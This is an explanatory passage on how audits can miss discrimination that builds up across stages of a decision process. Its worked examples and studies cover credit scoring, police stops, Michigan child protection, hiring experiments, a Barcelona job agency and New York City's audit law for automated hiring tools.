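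Columbia DAPLab's *MortarBench* (2026) comes closer to the early stages by testing AI on the checks that staff make while putting an application together, such as matching payslips to bank deposits. Three general-purpose models, given little more than the loan documents, got between 51% and 77% of the answers exactly right. The researchers also asked models which deposits in a bank statement might have come from abroad. The models flagged 13.3% of deposits linked to English names and 77% of those linked to non-English names (Conte, *In a New Test, AI Mortgage Assistants Got Nearly 1 in 4 Answers Wrong*, 2026). A lender that relied on these flags would ask for far more paperwork from applicants whose deposits were linked to non-English names, and some of them would probably give up.

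Lenders can test these systems with the method Hanson and colleagues used on loan originators. An auditor can send an assistant thousands of matched enquiries that differ only in the name, and count how many reach a human. This should be easier than testing salespeople, because software can log every call and every score. The records are hard to get, however, because outside vendors run most of these tools and, according to an article in National Mortgage Professional, often refuse to disclose how their models weigh each factor. The article advises lenders to renegotiate the contract or change vendors if they cannot get the data needed for testing.

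## How an audit's controls can hide earlier decisions

The controls in a lending audit, such as credit score and income, partly reflect earlier decisions by other lenders, employers and schools. If those institutions treated one group unfairly, an auditor who compares applicants with the same scores and incomes removes that unfairness from the comparison. This can happen even if everyone who wants a loan applies for one.

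### Equal scores, unequal histories

Suppose 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B apply for a credit card, and all of them would repay. Years ago, other lenders gave low credit limits to 20% of group A and 50% of group B, although both groups were equally reliable. Low limits lower credit scores, because scoring formulas penalize borrowers for using a large share of their available credit. Someone who puts $800 a month on a card uses 80% of a $1,000 limit but only 16% of a $5,000 limit. In this example, everyone with a low limit has a low score and everyone else has a high one. The new lender approves 80% of high scorers and 40% of low scorers, whatever their group.

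| | Group A | Group B | B's rate ÷ A's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with high scores | 800 | 500 | |
| Approved | 640 (80%) | 400 (80%) | 1.00 |
| Applicants with low scores | 200 | 500 | |
| Approved | 80 (40%) | 200 (40%) | 1.00 |
| All approved | 720 (72%) | 600 (60%) | 0.83 |

An auditor finds no gap when comparing applicants within each score band or when running a regression that controls for credit score. Even the raw approval ratio of 0.83 is above the 0.80 warning line. Yet the lender has refused 400 reliable people in group B and only 280 in group A. Adding more controls, such as the applicant's average credit limit, would not help if they also reflect earlier decisions.

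Leaving the score out of the comparison would not settle the matter, because a raw gap also reflects any real difference in reliability. The lender's repayment records offer a partial check. Suppose each group also contains 200 applicants who would not repay, all with low scores. Group A's 400 low scorers then include 200 reliable people, and group B's 700 include 500. If the lender approves 40% of low scorers at random, about half of group A's low-scoring borrowers will repay, compared with 71% of group B's. The lender could see from these rates that a low score understates the reliability of people in group B. But a lender that refused every low scorer would have no repayment records for them.

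### Direct, systemic and total discrimination

Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination*, give formulas for splitting such a gap into parts. In their model, a decision-maker sees a person's group and some signals, such as a credit score, and uses a rule to turn these into a decision. The researcher chooses a reference qualification, the characteristic two people must match on to count as equally qualified. In the card example, it is whether the person would repay.

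Let R(g, s) be the lender's approval rate for people in group g with score s, and let q be the reference qualification. The three kinds of discrimination are then:

direct(s) = R(A, s) − R(B, s)

total(q) = E[R(A, S) | A, q] − E[R(B, S) | B, q]

systemic(q) = E[R(A, S) | A, q] − E[R(A, S) | B, q]

The expression E[… | B, q] means the average over the scores that people in group B with qualification q actually have. Direct discrimination is a difference in treatment between people with the same score. Total discrimination is the difference in approval rates between equally qualified people in the two groups, whatever their scores. Systemic discrimination is the gap that remains when the researcher applies group A's rule to both groups, so it comes from differences in their scores. Subtracting systemic from total discrimination leaves the average direct discrimination that people in group B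 face.

In the card example, direct discrimination is zero, and systemic and total discrimination are both 12 percentage points. If the lender also approves group B's low scorers at only 30%, group B's approval rate falls to 55% and total discrimination rises to 17 points. Group B's approval rate would have been 60% under group A's rule, so 12 points are systemic and 5 are direct.

The split depends on which group's rule the researcher applies to both groups. Under group B's harsher rule, group A's approval rate would be 70% and group B's 55%, so 15 points of the gap would be systemic and 2 direct. The harsher rule affects only low scorers, and group B has more of them. Bohren and colleagues accept both versions, so a careful analyst would report both.

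The disparity an audit finds can depend on its reference qualification, meaning what it holds equal across groups. Bohren and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary clinic, where a nurse writes down each patient's history and a doctor decides whether to recommend a cancer test. Three economists study the clinic and get different results only because they hold patients equal at different stages. The first gives the doctor identical files for Black and white patients, and finds that the doctor recommends the test slightly less often to white patients. The second has Black and white patients tell the nurse the same story. The doctor then recommends the test slightly more often to white patients, because the nurse describes their histories in more serious language. The third tests everyone for cancer and compares patients with the same result. Among them, the doctor recommends the test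 much more often to white patients, because Black patients are less likely to know their family's medical history.

Earlier decisions can change the person as well as the record. If low credit limits stopped some people from paying for training, they might now earn less and be less able to repay. An auditor would miss this effect by comparing people who are equally able to repay today, but would include it by comparing people who were equally able to repay ten years ago. Bohren and colleagues call this effect on the person technological systemic discrimination, and call distortion of the record informational systemic discrimination.

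*Treatment effects without multicollinearity?* (2024) applies the decomposition to earnings and estimates a total gap of about $3,740 a year between Black and white workers, of which about $2,230 is direct. On these figures, a study of direct discrimination alone would miss the systemic part, about 40% of the total. Such estimates depend on which background characteristics the researchers include, because anything they leave out can end up in either the direct or the systemic part.

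Bohren and colleagues avoided this problem with an experiment they call an iterated audit. They used an earlier field study, in which employers had moved Black applicants forward less often than equally qualified white ones, to set how much entry-level experience each group would have gained. They then wrote fictitious résumés that paired typically white names with the white applicants' experience, typically Black names with the same experience, or typically Black names with the more limited experience that Black applicants would have gained. According to the study's registry entry, *Systemic Discrimination Iterated Audit* (Imas, 2023), 208 hiring managers each rated four résumés by how likely they were to hire the applicant.

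The managers rated the résumés with Black names and limited experience about 20% of a standard deviation below those with white names. When experience was the same, the difference between Black and white names was small and could have been due to chance. A conventional résumé audit compares only résumés with the same experience, so it would have found little or nothing. The managers rated invented people and hired nobody, but the journal version of *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2025) also reports a field experiment in which racial discrimination built up over several rounds of hiring. Employers discriminated more against inexperienced workers, which made it harder for those workers to gain the experience that later employers rewarded.

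### Testing only people whom an earlier stage let through

An audit can hide an earlier decision through its controls or through its choice of whom to test. An auditor of loan servicing can test only people who got loans, and a researcher studying police use of force usually has records only of people whom officers stopped.

*Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) shows how this can hide discrimination or even seem to reverse it. Suppose officers see 1,000 white and 1,000 Black civilians in identical circumstances. In each group, 100 people are doing something serious and 300 something trivial. Officers stop everyone doing something serious, but only the Black civilians doing something trivial. They use force in 30% of the serious stops and 5% of the trivial ones, regardless of race.

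The police records will show that officers used force in 30 of 100 stops of white people (30%) and 45 of 400 stops of Black people (about 11%), so officers appear to treat white people more harshly. But 15 of the Black civilians experienced force only because officers stopped them for something they ignored in white people. If the records note how serious each case was, a researcher can compare only the serious stops and will find no gap, but that comparison leaves out those 15 people.

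Knox and colleagues derive a correction that uses ρ, the share of stops of minority civilians that officers would not have made if the person had been white:

true gap = recorded gap + ρ × (rate of force among stopped white people)

In the example, ρ is 300 out of 400, or 0.75. The recorded gap is 11.25% − 30% = −18.75%, and the correction adds 0.75 × 30% = 22.5%. The true gap is therefore 3.75%, which over 400 stops is the same 15 people.

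An analysis of roughly five million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2003 and 2013 implied, when it ignored bias in the stops, that officers had handcuffed about 10,000 Black and Hispanic people because of their race. Correcting for that bias raised the estimate to about 56,000. It also raised the estimated share of force against Black and Hispanic civilians that was discriminatory from 10% to 39%.

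These figures depend heavily on ρ, which cannot be calculated from the stop records because they leave out people whom officers let pass. Knox and colleagues used values from earlier research, 32% for Black civilians and 35% for Hispanic civilians. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2026) later reported in a *Corrigendum* that a coding error had set ρ at 35% for both groups in one set of results, and that fixing it changed the numbers only slightly. Knox and colleagues also assume that officers never stop white people in circumstances where they would let a minority civilian go, and that the records capture any differences in how officers come to meet each group. They suggest that researchers could avoid guessing ρ by counting everyone officers encounter, for example with traffic cameras.

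Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) reply in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* that researchers can still learn something by studying people who got through an earlier stage. Their example is a prosecutor who reads a police report and decides whether to charge the arrested person. Even if the officer discriminated when making the arrest, a researcher can ask whether the prosecutor would have decided differently if the report had given a different race. The arrest happened before the prosecutor learned the person's race, so it is part of the background to the charging decision.

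The answer is valid if, among arrested people with the same recorded characteristics, a person's actual race is unrelated to how the prosecutor would decide under either description of their race. Gaebler and colleagues call this condition subset ignorability. It can hold even if the arrests were discriminatory, but it fails if the prosecutor uses information that the researcher lacks and that differs by race. For example, it would fail if prosecutors used witness statements that researchers didn't have and that were more often available in white people's cases.

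The two papers mostly answer different questions. In the policing example, officers who have stopped someone for a serious matter use force 30% of the time regardless of race, so by Gaebler and colleagues' definition there is no discrimination at the second stage. Knox and colleagues also count force that followed from a discriminatory stop, so they find 15 extra victims. The papers do disagree about how often subset ignorability holds. Knox and colleagues think it is implausible in policing, because an officer's suspicion can lead to both the stop and the force and rarely appears fully in the report.

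Gaebler and colleagues' method works much better for an automated credit decision, because an auditor can obtain every input that the model used and so measure the lender's direct discrimination almost exactly. But the measurement doesn't show how people got their credit scores.

The same selection affects the data that developers use to build and test models. Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues (2020), in *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness*, examine datasets that include only people approved in the past. A widely used German credit dataset, for example, shows whether borrowers repaid but includes nobody the bank turned down. A model built on it can make mistakes equally often for both groups of borrowers, but its error rates can differ between the groups once the lender uses it on all applicants. Collecting more records of the same kind does not fix the problem.

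Goel and colleagues tried several methods for building fair models on data that left some people out. On a dataset of criminal defendants, one method kept the difference between two groups' false positive rates below 0.2 percentage points in the incomplete training data, but the difference was 6.1 points in the test data.

How much a developer can learn from past lending data depends on who made the decisions. If software made them using only recorded information, the developer can still learn how that information relates to repayment, at least for the kinds of people the software sometimes approved. If loan officers also used impressions they never wrote down, and those impressions helped predict repayment, the developer can't learn even that relationship from the data.

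### Two stages of child protection in Michigan

To separate the stages of a process, a researcher needs records from each stage and a way to account for people whose outcomes nobody observed. Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*, had both for Michigan's child protection service. When someone calls the state hotline to report abuse or neglect, a screener talks to the caller for about 15 minutes and decides whether to order an investigation. Screeners order one in about 60% of cases. An investigator then visits the family and has up to 30 days to complete the case. Investigators place about 3.5% of the children whose cases they investigate in foster care, for an average of 17 months.

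The researchers used 206,570 calls handled by 162 screeners and 244,576 investigations by 814 investigators. Assignment was close to random at both stages because the phone system sends each call to the screener who has waited longest, and local offices give investigators cases in rotation. They left out sexual abuse cases and repeat reports, which do not follow the rotation.

The service is supposed to remove children only if they would be in danger at home, so the researchers compared Black and white children who faced the same risk there. They treated a child as at risk if the service would open another investigation within six months of leaving the child at home. As with the refused borrower, nobody can observe what would have happened at home to a child in foster care.

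Randomly assigning calls to screeners avoids this problem. Screeners whose calls almost never lead to foster care receive much the same mix of calls as their colleagues. Nearly all the children in their cases stay at home, so later records show how common the risk was among children in all the calls. The researchers plotted the figures for every screener and extended the line to the point where no child goes into care. They estimated that 12.9% of Black children and 14.1% of white children in the calls were at risk.

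The researchers used these averages to work out how screeners treated children at equal risk. Of 1,000 Black children, about 129 are at risk. Suppose the records show that screeners turned away 47 of the 1,000 who then had another investigation within six months. Screeners must have sent the other 82 at-risk children, or 64% of the at-risk group, to an investigator. The researchers made the same calculation for white children and for children not at risk, then repeated it for the investigators.

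The table gives the Black rate minus the white rate in percentage points. The first row comes from an ordinary regression that controls for recorded details of the child and the case.

| Comparison | Screeners order an investigation | Investigators place the child in care | Both stages together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children with similar records | 3.7 | 1.0 | |
| Children at equal risk | 5.0 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
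| At-risk children only | 3.8 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| Children not at risk only | 5.2 | 0.8 (could be chance) | about 0.5 (could be chance) |

The gap at equal risk was about 35% larger for screeners and nearly 70% larger for investigators than a standard audit with controls would have shown. One reason is that white children in the system were at slightly higher risk than Black children, and the controls did not capture this difference. Some controls may also reflect the effects of discrimination.

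Across both stages, a call about a Black child was 1.1 percentage points more likely to end in foster care than a call about a white child at the same risk. That gap is 55% of the overall rate, since only 2% of all calls end in foster care. In percentage points, it is smaller than the investigators' gap of 1.7 because many calls never reach an investigator.

To divide the gap between the stages, the researchers used the same kind of arithmetic as in the split between direct and systemic discrimination:

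gap in care = (screeners' gap × investigators' placement rate) + (investigators' gap × share of calls that screeners pass on)

For at-risk children, the screeners' part of the gap is about 0.3 points, which is the 3.8-point gap in screening rates multiplied by 7.6%, the rate at which investigators place at-risk white children. The investigators' part is about 3.7 points, which is the 5.8-point gap in placement rates multiplied by about 63%, the share of calls about at-risk Black children that screeners pass on. Another method uses the placement rate for Black children and the screening rate for white children. Across all children, the screeners' share of the gap is 13% by one method and 19% by the other.

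Investigators' decisions accounted for most of the gap. Screeners' decisions differed more by race in percentage points, but most of the children they passed on to investigators stayed at home anyway. An auditor who examined only the investigators, and had a good measure of risk, would have found more than four-fifths of the gap. Fully correcting the investigators' decisions would still leave the remaining 13% to 19%.

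It is less clear whom the gap harms. Investigators placed 13.4% of at-risk Black children in foster care, compared with 7.6% of at-risk white children. Earlier research in Michigan found that foster care improved schooling and reduced later crime for children whose cases could have gone either way. Baron and colleagues therefore suggest that investigators may be leaving too many white children in dangerous homes. They roughly estimate that lowering the Black placement rate to match the white rate would widen the gap in adult convictions between Black and white people by 10%.

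The estimates rest on the assumption that screeners and investigators affect a child's later risk only through the foster care decision, but an investigator's visit might itself change how parents behave. When the researchers dropped this assumption, they still found an investigator gap of between 0.9 and 1.5 points. Their measure of risk, new investigations, is also imperfect because each one depends on someone making another report. If people report Black families too readily, Black children look more at risk than they are, and the true gap is larger than the estimate.

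Even a child's recorded race is the result of an earlier decision, because investigators usually enter it themselves. In a follow-up analysis in *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions*, Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2024) linked the cases to school records, where race is self-reported. About 9% of white children and 11% of Black children had a different race in the child protection files, often "multiracial" or "other". Studies that compare only children whom investigators recorded as Black or white drop these cases, and the researchers estimate that this hides about 24% of the gap in placement decisions.

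### Whether a decision-maker answers only for its own step

A lender could reasonably object that it did not set the old credit limits and should be blamed only for its own decisions. The lender in the card example treated everyone with the same score alike, so an audit that reports no direct discrimination describes its conduct correctly. If the lender tried to correct the scores by adding points for people in group B, it would be treating applicants differently by group, which US credit law forbids.

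But the lender's own step includes choosing which records to rely on. Bohren and colleagues point to *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a US Supreme Court case about a company that required a high school diploma for transfers between jobs. The company applied the rule to Black and white workers alike, and was not responsible for the school discrimination that left fewer Black workers with diplomas. It still lost, because the diploma was unrelated to whether a worker could do the job. Similarly, the card lender could look for a less discriminatory model, such as one that gives less weight to how much of their limit people use.

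Decision-makers may not fully allow for earlier unfairness even when they know about it. The hiring managers in the iterated audit knew why the applicants had different amounts of experience, and they still marked down the résumés with less. In a more direct laboratory test, Bohren and colleagues randomly assigned workers to two groups, then inflated one group's performance scores and deflated the other's. Some participants predicted workers' performance from these scores, and others predicted it from the first participants' assessments. All the participants knew about the distortion and earned money for accuracy. The first participants corrected for only part of it, and the others made no statistically significant correction. Auditors therefore have reason to measure the effect of earlier decisions even if the next decision-maker knows about them.

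The objection is weakest when one organisation runs both stages. A Michigan investigator can fairly say that someone else chose the cases, but the child protection service employs both the screeners and the investigators. A bank is in a similar position if its applicants' scores partly reflect credit limits it set.

The objection is a good reason not to go back indefinitely. If a researcher treats everyone as equally qualified from the start, total discrimination becomes the raw gap between groups, and a lender would be held responsible for everything that happened to its applicants before they applied. Baron and colleagues went back only as far as the hotline. Teachers, doctors and neighbours may also discriminate when they decide whether to call, but most of them do not work for the service.

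The choice of which children an audit compares affects the remedy. In their follow-up, Baron and colleagues simulated an algorithm that recommends foster care when a child's predicted risk passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold for white children by about 4% closed the gap among children who reached an investigator. Closing the gap among all children in the calls required lowering it by about another 2%, to make up for the screeners' earlier decisions.

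## How fair steps can add up to an unfair process

In Michigan, gaps at two stages of child protection combined to produce a gap in foster care, and an auditor with a good measure of risk could have seen the gap at either stage. Other processes are unfair as a whole even though no single stage would worry an auditor.

### Small gaps multiply

A group's chance of getting through a whole process is the product of its chances at each step, so the adverse impact ratios multiply too. Suppose 2,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, enter a four-step hiring process. Each step passes 50% of the people from group A who reach it and 45% of those from group B.

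| | Group A | Group B | B's rate ÷ A's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the process | 2,000 | 2,000 | |
| Pass step 1 | 1,000 | 900 | 0.90 |
| Pass step 2 | 500 | 405 | 0.90 |
| Pass step 3 | 250 | 182 | 0.90 |
| Pass step 4 | 125 | 82 | 0.90 |
| Whole process | 6.25% | 4.1% | 0.66 |

If each of four steps has a ratio of 0.90, every step is well above the 0.80 warning line, but the overall ratio is 0.66. Two such steps give 0.81 and three give 0.73. To reach 0.80 overall, each step needs a ratio of about 0.95 in a four-step process and about 0.97 in a seven-step process.

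Significance tests do not solve this problem, because fewer people reach each later step. The gap of five percentage points is 3.2 standard errors at step 1 but only 1.0 at step 4, so an auditor who had only the file for step 4 would reasonably attribute it to chance. Over the whole process, the gap is 3.1 standard errors. An auditor following the 1978 hiring guidelines would catch it, because those guidelines call for checking an employer's whole selection process first. A vendor that tests only its own screening software has data for only one step, which is one row of the table.

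If every step had a ratio of exactly 1.00 among the people who reached it, the whole process would also have a ratio of 1.00. But developers often test a component separately, without knowing what will come before or after it. In that case, the whole process may be unfair even if every component gets a perfect result.

### Fair parts that make an unfair whole

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, examine whether a system is fair when all its parts are. They mostly use a standard called individual fairness, under which people who are similar for the purposes of a task should have similar chances. If D(u, v) is the distance between two people on a scale from 0 to 1, and p is each person's chance of a good outcome, the standard is:

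|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v)

Two equally qualified people have a distance of 0, so they must have the same chance.

Their main example is online advertising. Suppose two firms want a website's only advertising slot. A household goods firm has a 60% chance of bidding for each woman and a 20% chance for each man, because women in this example are more likely to buy. A recruiter has a 50% chance of bidding for each qualified person, regardless of sex. The household goods firm offers more money, so it wins whenever both bid. A qualified woman sees the job advert only if the recruiter bids and the other firm does not, which happens 0.40 × 0.50 = 20% of the time. For a qualified man, it happens 0.80 × 0.50 = 40% of the time.

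Women therefore see the job advert half as often as equally qualified men. An auditor who checked the recruiter's bids would calculate a ratio of 1.00, and one who checked the household goods firm would find a difference that its own market explains. Dwork and Ilvento prove that, for any two tasks on which people differ, some selection rules are fair separately but unfair when the tasks compete for the same person, whatever method the system uses to choose between them.

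As a remedy, they also propose picking a task at random before anyone bids. If the website flips a coin to decide which firm may bid, women and men each see the job advert 25% of the time. But this leaves more slots empty. The auction fills the slot for 80% of women and 60% of men, while the coin flip fills it for only 55% of women and 35% of men.

The recruiter might try to fix the problem alone by bidding more for women, but that can hide it. If the household goods firm bids most for new mothers, the recruiter's extra bids will mainly reach other women. The advert could then reach women and men equally often while most new mothers still don't see it. The recruiter would not find this in its records, because employers often have no data on who is a parent and may not be allowed to collect any.

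Selection tests that two groups pass at equal rates can also produce unequal results when combined. Dwork and Ilvento imagine a test that everyone in group B has a 75% chance of passing. Half of group A is certain to pass and the other half has a 50% chance, so group A also passes at 75%. If applicants must pass two such tests, 62.5% of group A succeed, compared with 56.25% of group B. If they need to pass only one of the two, 87.5% of group A succeed, compared with 93.75% of group B. A developer who gave each test to the whole population would find equal pass rates both times. An auditor who looked only at people who had already passed one test would find that 83% of those from group A pass the other, compared with 75% of those from group B.

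Unequal steps can also cancel out. Suppose one lender approves 80% of group A and 50% of group B, another does the reverse, and the two decide independently. Anyone in either group who applies to both has a 90% chance of getting at least one loan, yet each lender would fail an audit with an approval-rate ratio of 0.63. Someone who has time for only one application still faces unequal odds. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components separately cannot safely establish whether a system is fair.

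The effect can be extreme when a person's result depends on who else the company selected. In *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020), a company hires a team and later promotes its strongest member. Both steps look fair if every candidate has the same chance of joining a team. But if the company nearly always puts minority candidates alongside a stronger majority colleague, whether out of malice or to give each of them a mentor, few of them will win promotion. Two equally able people can end up with promotion chances of 0% and 100%, and an auditor who compares colleagues within each team will miss this because the two are on different teams.

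An auditor who tested the whole process at once would find most such cases, but Dwork and colleagues see drawbacks in relying on that test alone. It does not show which component to change, and the company would have to repeat it whenever it changed its pay or promotion policy. It can also miss differences in certainty. One candidate may get a job with a 70% chance of promotion, while an equally qualified one has a 70% chance of getting a job where promotion is certain and a 30% chance of getting one where it is impossible. Both have the same overall chance of promotion, so the test can miss the difference. Dwork and colleagues suggest designing the hiring step so that similar candidates have similar chances of joining similar teams. The company can then change its promotion rule later, within limits it sets in advance, without making the process unfair.

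### Equality at every stage or only at the end

An employer that wants equal outcomes can make every stage pass the same share of each group, or it can let the stages differ as long as the final selection rates are equal. *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection* (Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues, 2019) calls these local fairness and global fairness. Local fairness guarantees global fairness, but not the reverse.

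Local fairness can lead an employer to miss good candidates. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for 50 jobs, and 40 in each group would do the job well. The employer can interview 100 people, and an interview always reveals who is good. Group A's résumés also reveal this, but group B's provide no useful information, perhaps because these applicants worked in a country the employer does not know. The employer has decided to hire 25 people from each group.

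| | Equal at every stage | Equal only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews for group A | 50 | 30 |
| Interviews for group B | 50 | 70 |
| Good candidates found in group A | 40 | 30 |
| Good candidates found in group B | 20 | 28 |
| Good hires | 45 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

With equal interviews, the employer finds only 20 good candidates in group B and has to fill five jobs with weaker ones. If it interviews more people from group B, it finds enough.

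Emelianov and colleagues measure this loss with the "price of local fairness", which is the share of good hires under global fairness divided by the share under local fairness. Here it is 100% ÷ 90%, or 1.11. They also measure how unequal the first stage becomes when the employer requires equality only at the end. In the example, 70% of group B and 30% of group A get an interview, a difference of 0.40. Members of group A who are rejected at the résumé stage might well object, even though their group gets half the jobs.

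The researchers tested how large these effects can get on three public datasets, covering income, reoffending and credit. They reduced each dataset to six yes-or-no features and divided the features artificially between two stages. The price of local fairness reached 1.6 in the worst cases, meaning that requiring equality at both stages cut the share of good selections by 37.5%. When they required equality only at the end, the difference at the first stage reached 0.6 in some cases.

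The results depended on when the decision-maker learned which group people belonged to. If it knew from the start, requiring equality at both stages usually made the selection only slightly worse, but a selection that was equal only at the end could be very unequal at the first stage. If it learned this only at the second stage, a selection that was equal at the end tended to be nearly equal at the first stage too, and requiring exact equality there made the selection worse by a larger amount. In most cases a decision-maker could therefore come close to both goals, though it could not in a few cases where it learned group membership late.

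These results assume that the decision-maker knows exactly how each feature relates to being a good candidate and has unbiased records of which candidates were good. Real employers and lenders have neither that knowledge nor such records. Some also could not legally use the most efficient selection. US credit law, for example, forbids lenders to treat applicants differently by group. The study shows that the two standards can conflict badly, but it does not measure how often they do in actual hiring.

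### Callbacks and job offers

Hiring researchers have measured how much discrimination occurs at different stages. In a typical field experiment, they send employers fictitious applications with names that suggest different races or ethnicities, and count callbacks (invitations to interview). Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, describe this as a "thin slice" view of where discrimination can happen. They cite Rivera's research, which identified nine stages of hiring at elite firms, several of which are hard to test with a résumé.

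Quillian, Lee and Oliver (2020), in *Evidence from Field Experiments in Hiring Shows Substantial Additional Racial Discrimination*, gathered all 12 available field experiments that continued to the job offer, which covered more than 13,000 applications. Majority applicants received 53% more callbacks and 145% more job offers than comparable minority applicants.

The adverse impact ratios for these gaps are about 0.65 for callbacks and 0.41 for offers. An auditor who stopped at the callback would have found serious discrimination but missed about half of it. Dividing the first ratio by the second suggests that, among applicants who got an interview, majority applicants were roughly 60% more likely to get an offer.

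Quillian and colleagues' earlier draft, *Meta-Analysis of Field Experiments Shows Significantly More Racial Discrimination in Job Offers* (2018), covers fewer applications and puts the gap in offers at 128%, but it explains the method in detail. The experimenters trained actors, matched them on age, appearance and manner, and gave them equivalent invented credentials. The actors then applied for the same vacancies and went to the interviews. This is expensive and takes up a lot of employers' time, which raises ethical concerns. Only 13 of more than 100 field experiments on hiring followed applicants through to job offers, and the researchers dropped one of those because it used different kinds of jobs at the two stages.

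Quillian and colleagues had reasons to expect either more or less discrimination after the callback. Strongly prejudiced employers may reject minority applicants at the résumé stage, leaving fairer employers to interview them. Employers also learn more about each applicant in an interview, so they should rely less on stereotypes. But race is more obvious in person than from a name, meeting someone may trigger reactions that a résumé does not, and the manager who makes the offer may not be the person who chose whom to interview.

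In the published results, the size of the callback gap was only weakly correlated (0.21) with the amount of discrimination after the callback. Auditors therefore cannot estimate discrimination in offers by scaling up the callback gap. An employer that treats résumés evenly may still discriminate after the interview.

An earlier analysis of three such experiments, by Zegers de Beijl, reported that discrimination was worst at the start and then declined. It reached this opposite conclusion because it divided the cases of unequal treatment at each stage by the number of pairs who had originally applied. Quillian and colleagues illustrate the problem with 100 pairs. Employers favour the majority applicant in 20 pairs at the first stage and the minority applicant in 5, a net rate of 15%. Only 40 pairs continue, and employers then favour the majority applicant in 10 of them. That is 10% of the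 original 100 pairs, which looks like an improvement, but 25% of the 40 pairs who could still face discrimination.

The figure for job offers is less certain than the one for callbacks. Researchers cannot match actors perfectly, and an actor's behaviour may affect an interview. In some experiments a pair of actors continued only if both had succeeded so far, so Quillian and colleagues had to estimate what would have happened to the other pairs. Results also varied widely between experiments. In one US experiment Hispanic applicants received more offers than white ones, and in one small experiment majority applicants received 16 times as many offers as minority applicants. Still, the callback gap in these 12 experiments was very close to the gap in 65 others that stopped at the callback, so the employers do not seem to have been unusual.

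### Seven stages at a public job agency

Barcelona Activa, the city council's development agency, matches registered job seekers with employers. When an employer submits a vacancy, the agency assigns it to an analyst, who turns the requirements into search terms for a commercial platform called TalentClue. The platform returns a filtered list of profiles, which the analyst reviews to draw up a shortlist. The employer then interviews people and decides whom to hire. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) divides this process into seven stages and analyses about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

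Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that could be due to chance. This gives a rough adverse impact ratio of 0.93. Galdón-Clavell found larger gaps in shortlisting when looking at it by type of job.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
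| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

The shortlisting ratios for mid-salary and full-time jobs are below 0.80, as is the ratio for women aged 46 to 55, at 0.77. These gaps appear when the analysis breaks shortlisting down by salary, hours and age. An auditor with only the shortlisting data could have found them the same way, although Galdón-Clavell presents them as gaps an auditor misses without looking at the whole pipeline.

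Other findings did require data from more than one stage. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates the search matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those on the shortlists. Women's share also fell significantly in three other sectors, rose in healthcare, and showed no significant change in the remaining fifteen. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, but the data contained practically no candidates of that age. The agency may have failed to reach these people or filtered them out, or someone may have removed their records before the analysis.

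The study cannot separate the causes of these gaps, which could come from the mix of candidates, TalentClue's ranking or the analysts' choices. TalentClue lets users filter by sex and age, but the agency kept no record of the analysts' search terms or filters, so nobody can tell whether they used those options. The vendor did not disclose how its ranking works. The data also lacked candidates' qualifications, skills and experience, so either the men or the women on a shortlist may have been better qualified for some jobs.

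The near parity in hiring is also weaker evidence than it looks. Barcelona Activa does not systematically collect employers' decisions after they receive a shortlist, so the hiring figure rests on incomplete records. A quarter of all entries lacked the candidate's gender. Each entry is a pairing, so one person can appear many times, which makes the results look more statistically significant than they should.

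The timing of an audit mattered too. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate halved from about 18% to 9%. Those figures imply a ratio of roughly 0.70 in 2017 and 0.87 in 2022, so an auditor would have failed the agency in 2017 and passed it in 2022. Galdón-Clavell recommends continuous monitoring for this reason. The recommendation is sensible, though the author's organisation, Eticas, conducts audits of this kind.

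### What New York City's hiring audits count

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first US law of its kind, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026). An employer that uses an automated tool in hiring or promotion must have it independently audited every year, publish the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

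The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, or how often it scores them above the median. The auditor then calculates each group's adverse impact ratio by dividing its rate by the highest group's rate. The law does not set a minimum ratio.

An audit under the New York law covers one step of hiring. The auditor does not have to count people who never saw the job advert, or follow the selected candidates to interviews and offers, where Quillian and colleagues found as much additional discrimination as at the callback stage. The auditor also does not have to break down the results by salary or working hours. Age is not one of the categories, so the audit would not have revealed the missing older workers in Barcelona. Galdón-Clavell argues that such an audit would have cleared Barcelona Activa. That is plausible but unproven, because the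 comparison uses final hires, while a New York auditor would count the tool's own selections.

Few employers have published even this limited audit. Galdón-Clavell cites a 2024 study by Wright and colleagues, who checked 391 employers and found that 5% had posted an audit report. Of those audits, 96% reported ratios above 0.80. Employers that use no covered tool have nothing to post, so the other 95% did not all break the law. But an employer with a bad result has a reason not to publish it, so the published ratios may be better than is typical. Gerchick and colleagues later reviewed 116 public audits and described them as "incomplete evaluations of algorithmic bias".

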